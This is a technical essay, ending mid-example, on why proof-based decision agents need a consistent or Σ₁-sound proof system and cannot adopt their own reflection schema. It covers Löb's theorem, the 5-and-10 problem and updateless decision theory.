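# Why proof-based agents need a sound proof system and cannot simply assume they have one

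## Provability, consistency and soundness

A proof-based agent is a computer program that chooses an action by searching a formal mathematical system for theorems of the form "if the agent takes this action, that payoff follows". It compares the payoffs and takes the action with the best one. These proofs are a firm basis for a decision only if the theorems are true. If the proof system yields false theorems, the agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still take the worse action.

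Consistency, the weakest standard for trusting a proof system, requires only that the system prove no contradictions. Soundness requires that everything it proves be true. Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955 proved theorems that limit how much a system can prove about its own consistency or soundness.

### Formal systems and Peano arithmetic

A formal system has a precisely specified language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that an algorithm must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A computer can therefore check whether a finite list of sentences is a proof. Given enough time, it can also list all the system's theorems by checking every finite string of symbols to see whether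 it is a proof. But if the system is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether the system proves it.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. A few axioms fix how these behave, and PA adds the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and the next number after x has it whenever x does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property that its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given sentence is an axiom is routine. Below, S is the agent's proof system, which is PA or an extension of PA, and "S ⊢ φ" means that S proves the sentence φ.

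Gödel's coding lets sentences about addition and multiplication express claims about programs and payoffs. He assigned a number to every symbol, formula and proof so that a machine can convert an expression to its number and back. The same method works for computer programs and the records of their runs. Under the coding, "x is a proof in S of the formula y" becomes a relation between two numbers, which a formula of arithmetic can define. The sentence "some number codes a proof in S of φ" is then a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians abbreviate as □φ.

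S ⊢ φ is a claim about S, namely that S proves φ, whereas □φ is a sentence in the language of S that expresses this claim. S may or may not prove □φ.

### Searches that succeed

□φ is what logicians call a Σ₁ sentence, which states that some search succeeds. More exactly, a Σ₁ sentence has the form "there is a number x such that A(x)", where A(x) contains no unlimited search, so a computer can test any particular x in finite time. "This program halts" and "this equation has a solution in whole numbers" are both Σ₁ sentences. The negation of a Σ₁ sentence is a Π₁ sentence, which states that a search never succeeds.

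S proves every true Σ₁ sentence, a property called Σ₁-completeness. If "There is an x such that A(x)" is true, then A(n) holds for some number n. A finite calculation verifies this, and S can reproduce that calculation as a proof of A(n), from which the original sentence follows by logic. The proof needs only the few basic axioms, not induction. The argument does not extend to Π₁ sentences, because a search that never succeeds never finishes, so there is no finite calculation to turn into a proof.

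Löb isolated three facts about □ on which almost everything else depends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them for PA, and they hold in the same way for S:

- D1: if S ⊢ φ, then S ⊢ □φ.
- D2: S ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- D3: S ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 is a case of Σ₁-completeness, because if a proof of φ exists, then □φ is a true Σ₁ sentence, and S proves all true Σ₁ sentences. D2 formalizes in S the fact that a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ can be combined into a proof of χ. D3 is D1 formalized and proved in S. The list does not include the principle □φ → φ, "if S proves φ, then φ". This principle looks more innocent than any of the three, but Löb's theorem explains why it is absent.

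We also need the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, a machine can construct a sentence D such that S proves D ↔ A(the code of D). People often describe D as saying of itself that it has property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends caution with this description, because the lemma only gives an equivalence that S proves, and equivalent sentences can differ in meaning.

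### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1. The consistency of S is expressed by the sentence Con(S), defined as ¬□⊥, which means that no proof in S ends in ⊥. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if S is consistent, then S does not prove Con(S).

The argument uses a sentence G for which S proves G ↔ ¬□G. If S proved G, it would also prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore does not prove G. This argument can be formalized in S using D2 and D3, so S proves Con(S) → ¬□G, and therefore Con(S) → G. If S also proved Con(S), it would prove G, so a consistent S does not prove Con(S).

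The theorem applies only to proofs in S. For example, Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent, using a form of induction along an ordering much longer than that of the natural numbers (up to the ordinal ε₀). By the second theorem, PA cannot prove that this form of induction is valid.

The theorem also depends on how "provable" is formalized. J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant in which a proof of φ counts only if no proof with a smaller code refutes φ. If S is consistent, this variant picks out exactly the theorems of S, because no theorem has a refutation. Yet S easily proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense, because S has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, only finitely many candidate proofs have smaller codes, and S can check each one. This does little to get around the theorem, because S cannot prove that Rosser's notion agrees with the ordinary one about 0 = 1. If it could, it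 would also prove Con(S), which the theorem rules out.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite of Gödel's sentence. Take a sentence H that S proves equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H. Is H provable? Nothing obvious settles it either way. Löb's answer came out of a more general result about □φ → φ:

*If S ⊢ □φ → φ, then S ⊢ φ.*

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, since a system that proves φ also proves "if anything, then φ". So S proves □φ → φ for exactly those sentences φ that it proves, even though the implication may seem like a truism about proofs for every φ. For example, S refutes "7 is even", so if S is consistent, it does not prove "if S proves that 7 is even, then 7 is even".

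The proof assumes S ⊢ □φ → φ and uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence ψ for which S ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Informally, ψ is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Each line below is a theorem of S.

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). From line 1 by D1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). From line 2 by D2.
4. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ). An instance of D2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). From lines 3 and 4.
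6. □ψ → □□ψ. An instance of D3.
7. □ψ → □φ. From lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ. The assumption.
9. □ψ → φ. From lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ. From line 9 and the other half of the equivalence, (□ψ → φ) → ψ.
11. □ψ. From line 10 by D1.
12. φ. From lines 9 and 11.

The proof does not use the assumption until line 8, so lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ. Line 10 follows from line 9, though it feels like cheating. At line 9, S has proved the conditional equivalent to ψ, so S has proved ψ, and this supplies the antecedent of that conditional.

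Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. S proves □H → H, so S proves H. Gödel's second theorem also follows when φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(S), so if S proves Con(S), then S proves ⊥. S can also formalize the proof of Löb's theorem, so it proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ. This version matters whenever an agent reasons about what its own system proves.

Very little in the proof depends on arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, notes that it needs only the self-referential sentence and counterparts of D1, D2 and D3, and that □ could equally stand for what an agent believes or knows. He then applies this to S5, the most common formal logic of knowledge, which has as an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. Once the language admits sentences like ψ, Löb's argument shows that the agent knows every sentence, including false ones.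 Banning such sentences from the language avoids this result, but Ahrenbach thinks that a logic with the ban no longer describes reasoners like us. The ban is impossible for a system that contains PA, because the diagonal lemma produces these sentences.

### Three grades of trustworthiness

The properties at issue are these.

- S is *consistent* if it does not prove ⊥.
- S is *Σ₁-sound* if every Σ₁ sentence that it proves is true. Whenever S proves that a program halts, the program really does halt.
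- S is *sound* if every sentence that it proves is true.

"True" means true of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard model. (Textbooks also use "soundness" for a property of logical rules, namely that they never lead from premises that hold in some structure to a conclusion that fails in it. Every system with the usual rules has that property, even if its axioms are false, so it is no help here.)

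Consistency can be defined without any notion of truth, and the single sentence Con(S) expresses it in the language of S. Soundness is harder to express. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences of arithmetic, so no single sentence of S can express "everything that S proves is true". The usual substitute is the reflection schema, the infinite collection of all sentences □φ → φ. Restricted to Σ₁ sentences φ, the schema expresses Σ₁-soundness. By Löb's theorem, a consistent S cannot prove every instance of the schema, and adding the missing instances as axioms produces a new system with its own □.

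Soundness implies consistency, because if a sound system S proved ⊥, then ⊥ would be true and 0 would equal 1. Σ₁-soundness lies between the two in strength. Soundness implies it by definition, and it implies consistency because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including false Σ₁ sentences.

None of these implications holds in reverse. To see that consistency does not imply soundness, consider the theory T = PA + ¬Con(PA), which adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

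T is consistent if PA is. If T proved a contradiction, PA would prove that ¬Con(PA) leads to a contradiction, and would therefore prove Con(PA). By the second incompleteness theorem, PA would then be inconsistent.

Still assuming that PA is consistent, T also proves a falsehood, namely its own extra axiom. That axiom is a Σ₁ sentence, so T is not even Σ₁-sound. For example, a program that checks all the proofs of PA in order, and halts if it finds one ending in 0 = 1, will run forever, yet T proves that it halts. T's consistency is therefore not enough reason to trust what it proves.

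T can wrongly prove that the program halts without contradicting itself. For each particular number n, T correctly proves that the program has not halted by step n. T also proves that the program halts at some step, but there is no particular number n for which it proves that the program halts at step n. A contradiction would require infinitely many of the statements that the program has not halted by step n, and a proof can use only finitely many. The axioms of T do hold in some structure, as those of any consistent system do, but every such structure contains extra "infinite" elements greater than all the ordinary numbers, and one of these serves as the halting step.

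Gödel called a system ω-consistent if it never proves "some number has property A" while also refuting each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. For extensions of PA, soundness implies ω-consistency, and ω-consistency implies Σ₁-soundness.

Every proof in PA is also a proof in T, so T also proves that T itself is inconsistent, and therefore that T proves every sentence. Both claims are false, yet T never proves a contradiction.

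### What consistency secures

Consistency guarantees more than T might suggest, because if S is consistent, every Π₁ sentence it proves is true. Suppose that S is consistent and proves a Π₁ sentence π, which states that a certain search never succeeds. If π were false, the search would succeed somewhere, and "the search succeeds" would be a true Σ₁ sentence. S would then prove that sentence by Σ₁-completeness. Since S also proves π, S would be inconsistent.

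This holds for unsound systems too. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π₁ sentence because it states that a search for a counterexample never succeeds. If someone found a proof of it in T, the conjecture would be true despite T's false axiom, given only that PA is consistent. The same reasoning shows that Gödel's sentence G is true when S is consistent. S proves that G is equivalent to the Π₁ sentence "no number codes a proof of G", which is true because a consistent S does not prove G.

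S can even follow the argument. It proves that if π is false then its negation is provable (Σ₁-completeness, formalised in the way that D3 formalises D1), and from this it derives

Con(S) → (□π → π)

for every Π₁ sentence π. So a system that had Con(S) available as an extra premise would have the reflection schema for Π₁ sentences. S does not have it available, by the second theorem.

If a consistent system proves "this program never halts", then the program never halts. Consistency does not guarantee that the system is right when it proves "this program halts", which requires Σ₁-soundness. Σ₁-soundness also guarantees that the system is right when it proves "for every input, this program halts". A system that proves this also proves, for each particular input, that the program halts on it. Each of those is a Σ₁ sentence and therefore true, so the general sentence is true as well. But a Σ₁-sound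 system can still be wrong when it proves "there is an input on which this program never halts". How sound an agent's proof system must be therefore depends on the kind of sentence the agent acts on.

### Soundness as a further assumption

A proof system is not guaranteed to be sound. Gödel first assumed soundness in the informal introduction to his 1931 paper, where he considered systems in which every provable formula is true. He then explained that one purpose of the exact proof was to replace that condition with "a purely formal and much weaker one", which was ω-consistency. *On the Arithmetical Truth of Self-Referential Sentences* (Lajevardi and Salehi, 2019) draws attention to this passage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel also had a tactical motive. Some of the philosophers around him in Vienna regarded the notion of truth as suspect, so he worked hard to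 keep it out of the proof. Rosser later needed only plain consistency, because he used a different unprovable sentence.

Building on this history, Lajevardi and Salehi (2023) argue in *Soundness does not come for free (if at all)* that Gödel's theorems, as officially stated, nowhere assume that any theory is sound. Anyone who wants soundness has to add it as a separate premise, and they think that premise needs justification even for PA. They grant that mathematicians commonly assume PA to be sound, but call this "something like an article of faith". They hope that PA is sound, but they question whether anyone knows that it is sound, or even consistent, and whether a party to a debate may assume its soundness without argument.

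The paper replies to Christian Bennet and Rasmus Blanck, who had insisted on a sound base theory when comparing Gödel sentences. The referees for *Theoria* voted against it. The editor invited a revision, but the two authors put the paper online unchanged instead, so it has not passed peer review. Gödel's own words support its historical claim about him, so that claim does not depend on peer review.

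The quarrel with Bennet and Blanck grew out of a technical result that shows what goes wrong without soundness. In *There May Be Many Arithmetical Gödel Sentences*, Lajevardi and Salehi (2021) show that the sentences a system S proves equivalent to their own unprovability in S are all true if and only if S is sound. If S is consistent but unsound, at least one of these sentences is false. To see this, let A be a false sentence that S proves. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to (A ↔ ¬□G). Since S proves A, it also proves G ↔ ¬□G. By Gödel's argument, S does not prove G, so ¬□G is true. But A is false, so A ↔ ¬□G is false, and therefore G is false too.

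T gives a simpler example, close to one in their 2019 paper. T proves that T proves everything, including 0 = 1. It also refutes 0 = 1. T therefore refutes both sides of "0 = 1 if and only if 0 = 1 is unprovable in T", and so proves the equivalence. In fact the left side is false and the right side is true, so the equivalence is false. An unsound system can thus prove a false link between two sentences even when every step of the proof follows the system's rules. This is a concern for an agent that acts on proven links between actions and payoffs.

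The obvious argument for the soundness of PA is that its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules preserve truth, so every theorem is true. Lajevardi and Salehi wrote in 2019 that the structure of the numbers almost forces this belief on us, and their 2021 theorem relies on it to move from the provable equivalence for G to a true one. But the argument starts from the truth of the axioms, which is most of what a sceptic would question, and it uses a notion of arithmetical truth that PA cannot define. It persuades people who reason from outside PA and already have a view of what the numbers are like. That probably includes most readers, and they can safely assume that PA is sound, but PA itself does not supply this assumption. A separate assumption is needed for each extension of PA, since T is one of them.

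The words "if at all" in the 2023 title refer to a different difficulty. Set theory is a natural choice for anyone who wants a stronger proof system than PA, but the paper questions whether soundness has an agreed meaning there. Some set theorists hold that no single universe of sets exists for the theorems to be true of. Even among those who believe in one, two candidates for a "sound" set theory might differ on the continuum hypothesis, a question about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms leave open. This worry mostly doesn't apply to an agent whose theorems concern the outputs of programs, because Gödel's coding turns such theorems into sentences about numbers, for which "sound" keeps the meaning it had for PA.

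## What an agent that acts on proofs needs from its proof system

Suppose an agent must choose between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. The agent is a program, A(), which returns 5 or 10. A second program, U(), represents the world. It calls A() and returns the payoff in dollars. Neither program takes input or uses randomness, and A() has access to the source code of both.

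```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    for every string of at most N symbols:
        if the string is a proof in S of "A()=a → U()=u",
        where a is an action and u is a number:
            record the pair (a, u)
    if there are no recorded pairs: return a default action
    return the action from the pair with the highest u
```

This A() is a proof-based agent. The arrow is the "if ... then" of logic, which is false only when the first part is true and the second is false.

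A() searches for sentences about A(), so its source code has to refer to itself. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, notes that it can do this by quining, a standard technique by which a program reconstructs its own text. Quining does for programs roughly what the diagonal lemma does for sentences. A() also avoids an infinite regress, because it never runs U(). It only reads the code and checks a finite number of strings, so it always halts.

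S has short proofs of the two conditionals that we want the agent to find. Assume that A() returns 10. Then the first test in U() succeeds, and U() returns 10. This proves A()=10 → U()=10, and a similar proof gives A()=5 → U()=5. Neither proof uses the definition of A(). If N is large enough to include both proofs, the agent records (10, 10) and (5, 5), and if it records nothing else, it takes the 10 dollars. But S might also prove other conditionals about the same two actions, and the agent would record those too. This section describes what S must be like for the agent to choose well anyway.

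### Where the design came from

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) asked what follows if a decision-making program returns one output instead of another. The output affects programs that call the decision-making program, and also programs that call a logically equivalent one, since equivalent programs must return the same output. Dai treated the physical universe as one large program containing the agent, and proposed that the agent choose the output whose consequences for that program it prefers. This proposal, later called updateless decision theory (UDT), did not explain how the agent works out these consequences. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply beliefs about them, and left its design as an open problem.

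A year later Vladimir Slepnev replaced it with a proof search. The agent in his *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) is essentially the one above. It looks for proofs up to a maximum length, then returns the action with the biggest payoff found. Slepnev claimed credit only for the formalization, which he said built on an idea of Vladimir Nesov's that in turn built on Dai's. The notation A(), U() and S comes from Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), whose basic idea he worked out with Nesov. That version removes the length limit, which Slepnev called a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines it. An agent with an unlimited search needs an extra rule and a sounder S.

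An agent choosing between two bills doesn't need a proof search. Some readers of the 2010 post pointed out that the agent could replace the calls to A() in U() with each possible answer, run each version and compare the results. When one of them asked what the proof search added in such cases, Slepnev replied, "Admittedly, not much." The search becomes useful when the world contains the agent but nothing marks where it is. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that an agent is smaller than its environment, so the environment can also contain copies of it or things very like it. They also list environments with trustworthy predictions of the agent among the open problems of decision theory.

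Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, evaluates an action while holding the opponent's action fixed. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 2p + 1, so the theory recommends defection whatever p is. An agent that substitutes answers only where its own name appears in U() makes the same comparison. But if S proves that the opponent's program returns whatever A() returns, it also proves that A()=cooperate leads to 2 and that A()=defect leads to 1. The proof-based agent then cooperates. It doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because any proof about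 the payoff already accounts for the copy's action.

Benson-Tilsen addresses the same objection in *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014), which is that if the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, the agent could evaluate other programs that take each action and never reason about itself. Benson-Tilsen grants that this would give correct answers, but wants to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by logical deduction.

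That argument assumes that the payoff depends only on what A() returns. Slepnev accepts that if U() can inspect the agent's code or time its calculations, no agent does well in every world, because a world could single out any particular design and penalise it.

### Soundness as the designer's premise and as the agent's

There are two quite different ways to use the soundness of S, and discussions of these agents often confuse them.

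The designer uses soundness from outside S, taking "S is sound" as a premise in an ordinary mathematical proof that the agent does well. The agent would use soundness from inside S if its own reasoning went from "S proves φ" to φ. For that step, S would need to prove □φ → φ, where □φ means "S proves φ". By Löb's theorem, S proves this implication only if it already proves φ.

The LessWrong post *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) shows how a designer can use soundness (cousin_it is Slepnev's username). The post allows payoffs to be arbitrary real numbers. No general procedure can tell whether two such numbers are equal, so the agent cannot always identify the highest payoff. The agent instead spends a fixed time looking for proofs of A()=a → U()≥u, where u is a fraction, and takes the action with the highest proved lower bound. If S is sound, the conditional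 proved for that action is true. Its first part is also true because the agent takes the action, so the payoff is at least u.

The post applies this to Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that the agent will also take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. In U() the prediction is another call to A(), so it is always right. Let A()=1 mean taking only the closed box. S proves A()=1 → U()≥1,000,000, and the agent finds the proof if it has enough time. The highest bound it finds is then at least a million, whichever action that bound belongs to. Because S is sound, the agent receives at least a million. Only A()=1 pays that much, so we can conclude, without tracing the proof search, that the agent takes only the closed box.

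The agent needs its proof system S to be sound, but S does not have to prove that it is, just as a pocket calculator has to add correctly but does not have to prove that it does. The agent finds a proof of a conditional and returns an action, and nothing in its program mentions soundness.

The agent cannot repeat the designer's argument, because that argument assumes that S is consistent, and S does not prove its own consistency. One reader of Slepnev's 2010 post worried that an agent with proofs about both actions could infer that it will take the better one, and so prove that it will not take the other. From a proof of A()≠5, it could then derive that taking 5 leads to any payoff whatever. The reader then realized that to predict its own choice, the agent must rule out a further proof that the worse action yields even more, such as a proof of A()=5 → U()=42. The designer can rule this out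 by assuming that S is consistent, but the agent cannot. The same holds for the 2011 agent. Slepnev proves a lemma that S never assigns a wrong payoff to an action, but the proof assumes that S is sound, and an exchange in the comments confirms that S cannot prove the lemma.

A comment on another LessWrong post, *pitfalls with proofs*, conflates the two uses. It claims that Löb's theorem has useful meaning for an agent of this kind only if the agent is consistent and can prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. Anyone who relies on the agent does need its proof system to be consistent, but neither the proof of Löb's theorem nor the designer's argument assumes that S proves its own consistency.

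### Consistency is enough when both programs halt

The argument about lower bounds assumes that S is sound, which is more than the 5-and-10 agent needs. If S is consistent, A() and U() both halt, S proves A()=a → U()=u, and the agent returns a, then the payoff is u.

1. A() halts and returns a. S can reproduce this finite calculation, so S ⊢ A()=a.
2. From this and the conditional, S ⊢ U()=u.
3. U() also halts, and returns some number v. S can reproduce that calculation too, so S ⊢ U()=v.
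4. If u and v were different, S would prove that one run of U() returned two different numbers, which S also refutes. S would be inconsistent, so u = v.

Consistency is enough even for the real-valued payoffs in the 2012 post, provided that A() halts and U() can compute the payoff to any precision. "The payoff is at least u" then means that no approximation, however fine, shows the payoff to be below u. This is a Π₁ sentence, and every Π₁ sentence that a consistent S proves is true.

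The agent above records every payoff it finds and acts on the highest, so the result implies that it receives the highest payoff it recorded. The search therefore never finds a proof that either action yields more than the agent receives. In the 5-and-10 case, the agent has recorded (10, 10) and cannot receive more than 10, so it receives exactly 10. This holds for any consistent S whose proof of A()=10 → U()=10 fits within the limit. The agent takes the 10 dollars even if S is T, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), which has a false axiom.

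Slepnev gives a similar explanation of why the agent works. If the agent could derive a contradiction from the assumption that it takes some action, it could also prove that this action pays an arbitrarily high amount. It would then take the action, and S would be inconsistent. In the 5-and-10 case, if S had a proof of A()≠5 a little shorter than N symbols, a few more steps would give A()=5 → U()=11. The agent would record (5, 11) and would have to receive at least 11 dollars, which U() never pays. So S has no proof of A()≠5 that short, and no such proof of A()≠10 either. S can prove A()=10 by reproducing the agent's whole run, but that proof includes the entire search and is far longer than N symbols.

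The agent does not need S to be consistent. It examines only proofs of at most N symbols, so the designer needs only that no proof this short assigns a false payoff to the action taken. Suppose PA is inconsistent, but its shortest proof of a contradiction is extremely long. If the agent acted on a false conditional, its proof and the records of what A() and U() did would together yield a contradiction. So if the shortest contradiction in PA is longer than the two combined, the agent never acts on a false conditional. The records are much longer than N symbols, because the run of A() alone goes through every string of up to N symbols. This condition is therefore stricter than requiring that PA have no proof of a contradiction within N symbols, but still weaker than consistency.

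The result covers only the action that the agent takes. If A() returns 10, then A()=5 is false, so A()=5 → U()=u is true for every u, including 0 and a million. Soundness does not help here, because it only rules out proofs of false statements. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post noted that the argument confirms the payoff of the chosen action but does not establish what the payoff would have been if the agent had chosen otherwise. The commenter doubted that this question had any clear meaning beyond the theorem that the search happens to find.

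How much this matters depends on the agent. Fallenstein contrasts agents that maximise with agents that only look for a good enough outcome. An agent that wants at least 7 dollars can look for an action a with a proof of A()=a → U()≥7 and take it. It doesn't compare actions, so the result covers everything it relies on. An agent that wants the most money has to compare its action with one it will not take. The agent above can do this safely because it keeps every payoff it finds. If it kept only the first payoff proved for each action, a valid proof could lead it to take the 5 dollars even if S is sound.

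The guarantee also requires the program that searches for proofs to be the program that acts. Soares and Fallenstein describe a search that examines a different agent, one that always returns Low. The actions High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this agent does not return Med, and therefore also proves "if it returns Med, the payoff is 3". A search that considers Med before High then reports Med as the best action available. This report is wrong even if PA is sound, since the conditional is true only because the agent never returns Med. When A() searches for proofs about A(), it returns the action that the search selects, which makes the first part of the chosen conditional true.

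### A ticket that never pays

Consistency is no longer enough when U() might not halt. Suppose someone offers the agent a 1-dollar ticket that never expires. The seller will check the proofs of PA one after another and pay 100 dollars if one ends in 0 = 1.

```
U():
    if A() = decline: return 0
    if A() = buy:
        check the proofs of PA in order
        until one of them ends in 0 = 1
        return 99
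```

Here U()=99 means "U() halts and returns 99". We assume, as most mathematicians do, that PA is consistent, so the ticket is worthless.

Suppose the agent uses T as its proof system. T includes the axiom that PA proves a contradiction, so T proves that the seller's search ends and, in a few more steps, that A()=buy → U()=99. T also proves A()=decline → U()=0, so the agent pays its dollar, but the ticket never pays out and U() runs forever.

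T proves U()=99 and remains consistent. The argument for halting programs fails at step 3, which needs U() to return a number that could conflict with the predicted 99. Here U() never returns a number, so no finite calculation contradicts U()=99.

A deadline would change the agent's decision. Suppose that the ticket pays only if the contradiction turns up among the first n proofs, and that U() returns −1 if it does not. U() then halts whatever the agent does, so the earlier result applies. If the agent bought the ticket, its highest recorded payoff would have to be the true one, −1. But it has also recorded a payoff of 0 for declining, so it declines. The agent does this for every n, yet it buys the ticket with no deadline, because T proves that the search ends but also proves, for each n, that it does not end at the nth proof.

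Waiting does not correct the mistake, because each day the seller finds nothing, that result matches what T proves about that day. Adding a true axiom does not correct it either. According to a 2016 blog post from Oxford University Press, adding to a theory like T the true sentence that the theory is consistent produces an inconsistent theory. To repair the agent, its designer would have to remove the false axiom.

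Σ₁-soundness would have been enough to prevent the purchase. Suppose that S is Σ₁-sound and proves A()=a → U()=u, and that the agent returns a. As before, S proves A()=a and therefore U()=u. The sentence U()=u is Σ₁, because it states that a certain program halts with a certain output. Since S is Σ₁-sound, the sentence is true and the agent receives u. S does not need to be fully sound, because it could prove false sentences of more complicated kinds without affecting the payoff. The argument also does not assume that U() halts. A designer who already knows that U() halts can rely on consistency, but otherwise needs Σ₁-soundness.

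With an inconsistent S, the agent's behaviour is much harder to predict. T leads the agent to one definite mistake, which follows from what T proves about PA. An inconsistent S proves A()=a → U()=u for every action and every number, so its theorems give no reason to prefer any action. The agent's choice depends on which proofs it finds and in what order. In the discussion of Slepnev's 2010 post, a commenter considers an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma that acts as soon as it has a payoff for each option. If its system were inconsistent, it might find a proof that defecting yields 42 before the correct proof that defecting yields 2. An agent that considers short proofs first may well find the correct payoffs first and choose sensibly, but only because those proofs happen to be short.

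The 5-and-10 agent would do worse because it searches up to its limit. Once a proof of a contradiction fits comfortably within N symbols, the agent records enormous payoffs for both actions, and the highest is the largest number it can fit into a proof. "5" takes one symbol fewer to write than "10", which leaves room for a longer number, so the agent may well take the 5 dollars for that reason alone.

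## Whether an agent may assume that its own proof system is sound

A designer who builds an agent around S presumably believes that S is sound. It seems natural to give the agent the same belief, so that it can reason from "S proves φ" to φ. The argument for doing so goes like this:

1. The agent acts on sentences because S proves them.
2. Acting on a sentence commits the agent to its truth.
3. So the agent is already committed to the truth of everything that S proves. The language of S expresses this by the reflection schema, which consists of all the sentences □φ → φ.
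4. An agent may add to its axioms whatever it is already committed to, so it may add the reflection schema.

Adding soundness axioms to S produces a new system, so □ in those axioms could refer to either system. If it refers to the new system, then the new system proves every sentence. If it still refers to S, the addition is harmless, but the agent has assumed the soundness of a system it no longer uses.

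### A system with its own reflection schema

Let R be the system whose axioms are those of S plus □ᵣφ → φ for every sentence φ, where □ᵣ means "R proves". R is a well-defined formal system even though its axioms mention R, because a program that recognises these axioms can refer to its own code by quining, as A() does.

R proves every sentence, because it has □ᵣφ → φ as an axiom for each φ, and by Löb's theorem a system that proves this implication also proves φ. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) gives a derivation that does not need Löb's theorem. Each line of the derivation is a theorem of R.

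1. γ ↔ ¬□ᵣγ. The diagonal lemma supplies such a γ.
2. □ᵣγ → ¬γ. From line 1.
3. □ᵣγ → γ. The reflection axiom for γ.
4. ¬□ᵣγ. From lines 2 and 3.
5. γ. From lines 1 and 4.
6. □ᵣγ. From line 5 by D1.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, so R proves every statement. The derivation uses only one of Löb's three facts about provability, D1, so a designer can't make R consistent by finding a notion of provability for which D2 or D3 fails.

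In the 5-and-10 problem, let "10 is better" stand for the true sentence "A()=10 → U()=10 and A()=5 → U()=5". Let "5 is better" stand for the same sentence with the payoffs swapped, "A()=10 → U()=5 and A()=5 → U()=10". R has a reflection axiom for each sentence, so it proves both. An agent that acts on whichever of these proofs it finds first may then take either bill, depending on the order of its search, as it could with any inconsistent system.

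Adding the reflection axiom only for a few chosen sentences has the same effect as adding those sentences themselves as axioms. Suppose that R has just one such axiom, □ᵣφ → φ. By Löb's theorem, R proves φ. Conversely, a system with φ as an axiom trivially proves □ᵣφ → φ. If S already proves φ, the reflection axiom is redundant, and if S does not, the designer has assumed φ without a proof. If φ is "5 is better", the designer has assumed a falsehood, since the swapped payoffs are wrong whichever bill the agent takes.

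Assuming only consistency fails for the same reason, because Con(R) is the reflection axiom for ⊥. If R consists of S plus Con(R), then R proves its own consistency, so R is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) points out that the usual proof of that theorem also shows that S itself proves "if S is consistent, then S does not prove Con(S)."

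Ahrenbach finds the same problem in KD45, the usual formal logic of belief. KD45 has an axiom that an agent does not believe a contradiction, but none that the agent's beliefs are true. An agent in this logic believes every theorem of the logic, including the consistency axiom, so it believes that its beliefs are consistent. If the language allows self-referential sentences, Löb's argument shows that the agent believes a contradiction.

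### Trust in a weaker system

Let S′ be S plus all the sentences □φ → φ, where □ still means "S proves". If S is sound, it proves φ only when φ is true, so every new axiom is true and S′ is sound too. S′ proves the whole reflection schema for S, as well as Con(S), which S does not prove. It does not prove its own reflection schema, since doing so would make S′ inconsistent.

If S is PA, adding only Con(PA) gives PA+1, which is weaker than PA′, the system with the full schema, because PA′ proves that PA+1 is consistent. The proof in PA′ is by contradiction. If PA+1 were inconsistent, PA would prove ¬Con(PA), and ¬Con(PA) would follow by reflection. But the reflection axiom for ⊥ gives Con(PA), so PA+1 is consistent.

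This extra strength can change what an agent does. The previous section described a ticket that pays 100 dollars if a search through the proofs of PA ever finds a contradiction. Suppose the agent can now sell this ticket for a dollar, received immediately, but must pay the 100 dollars if the search succeeds. The agent sells if it finds a proof of "A()=sell → the search never succeeds" with at most N symbols, and otherwise declines.

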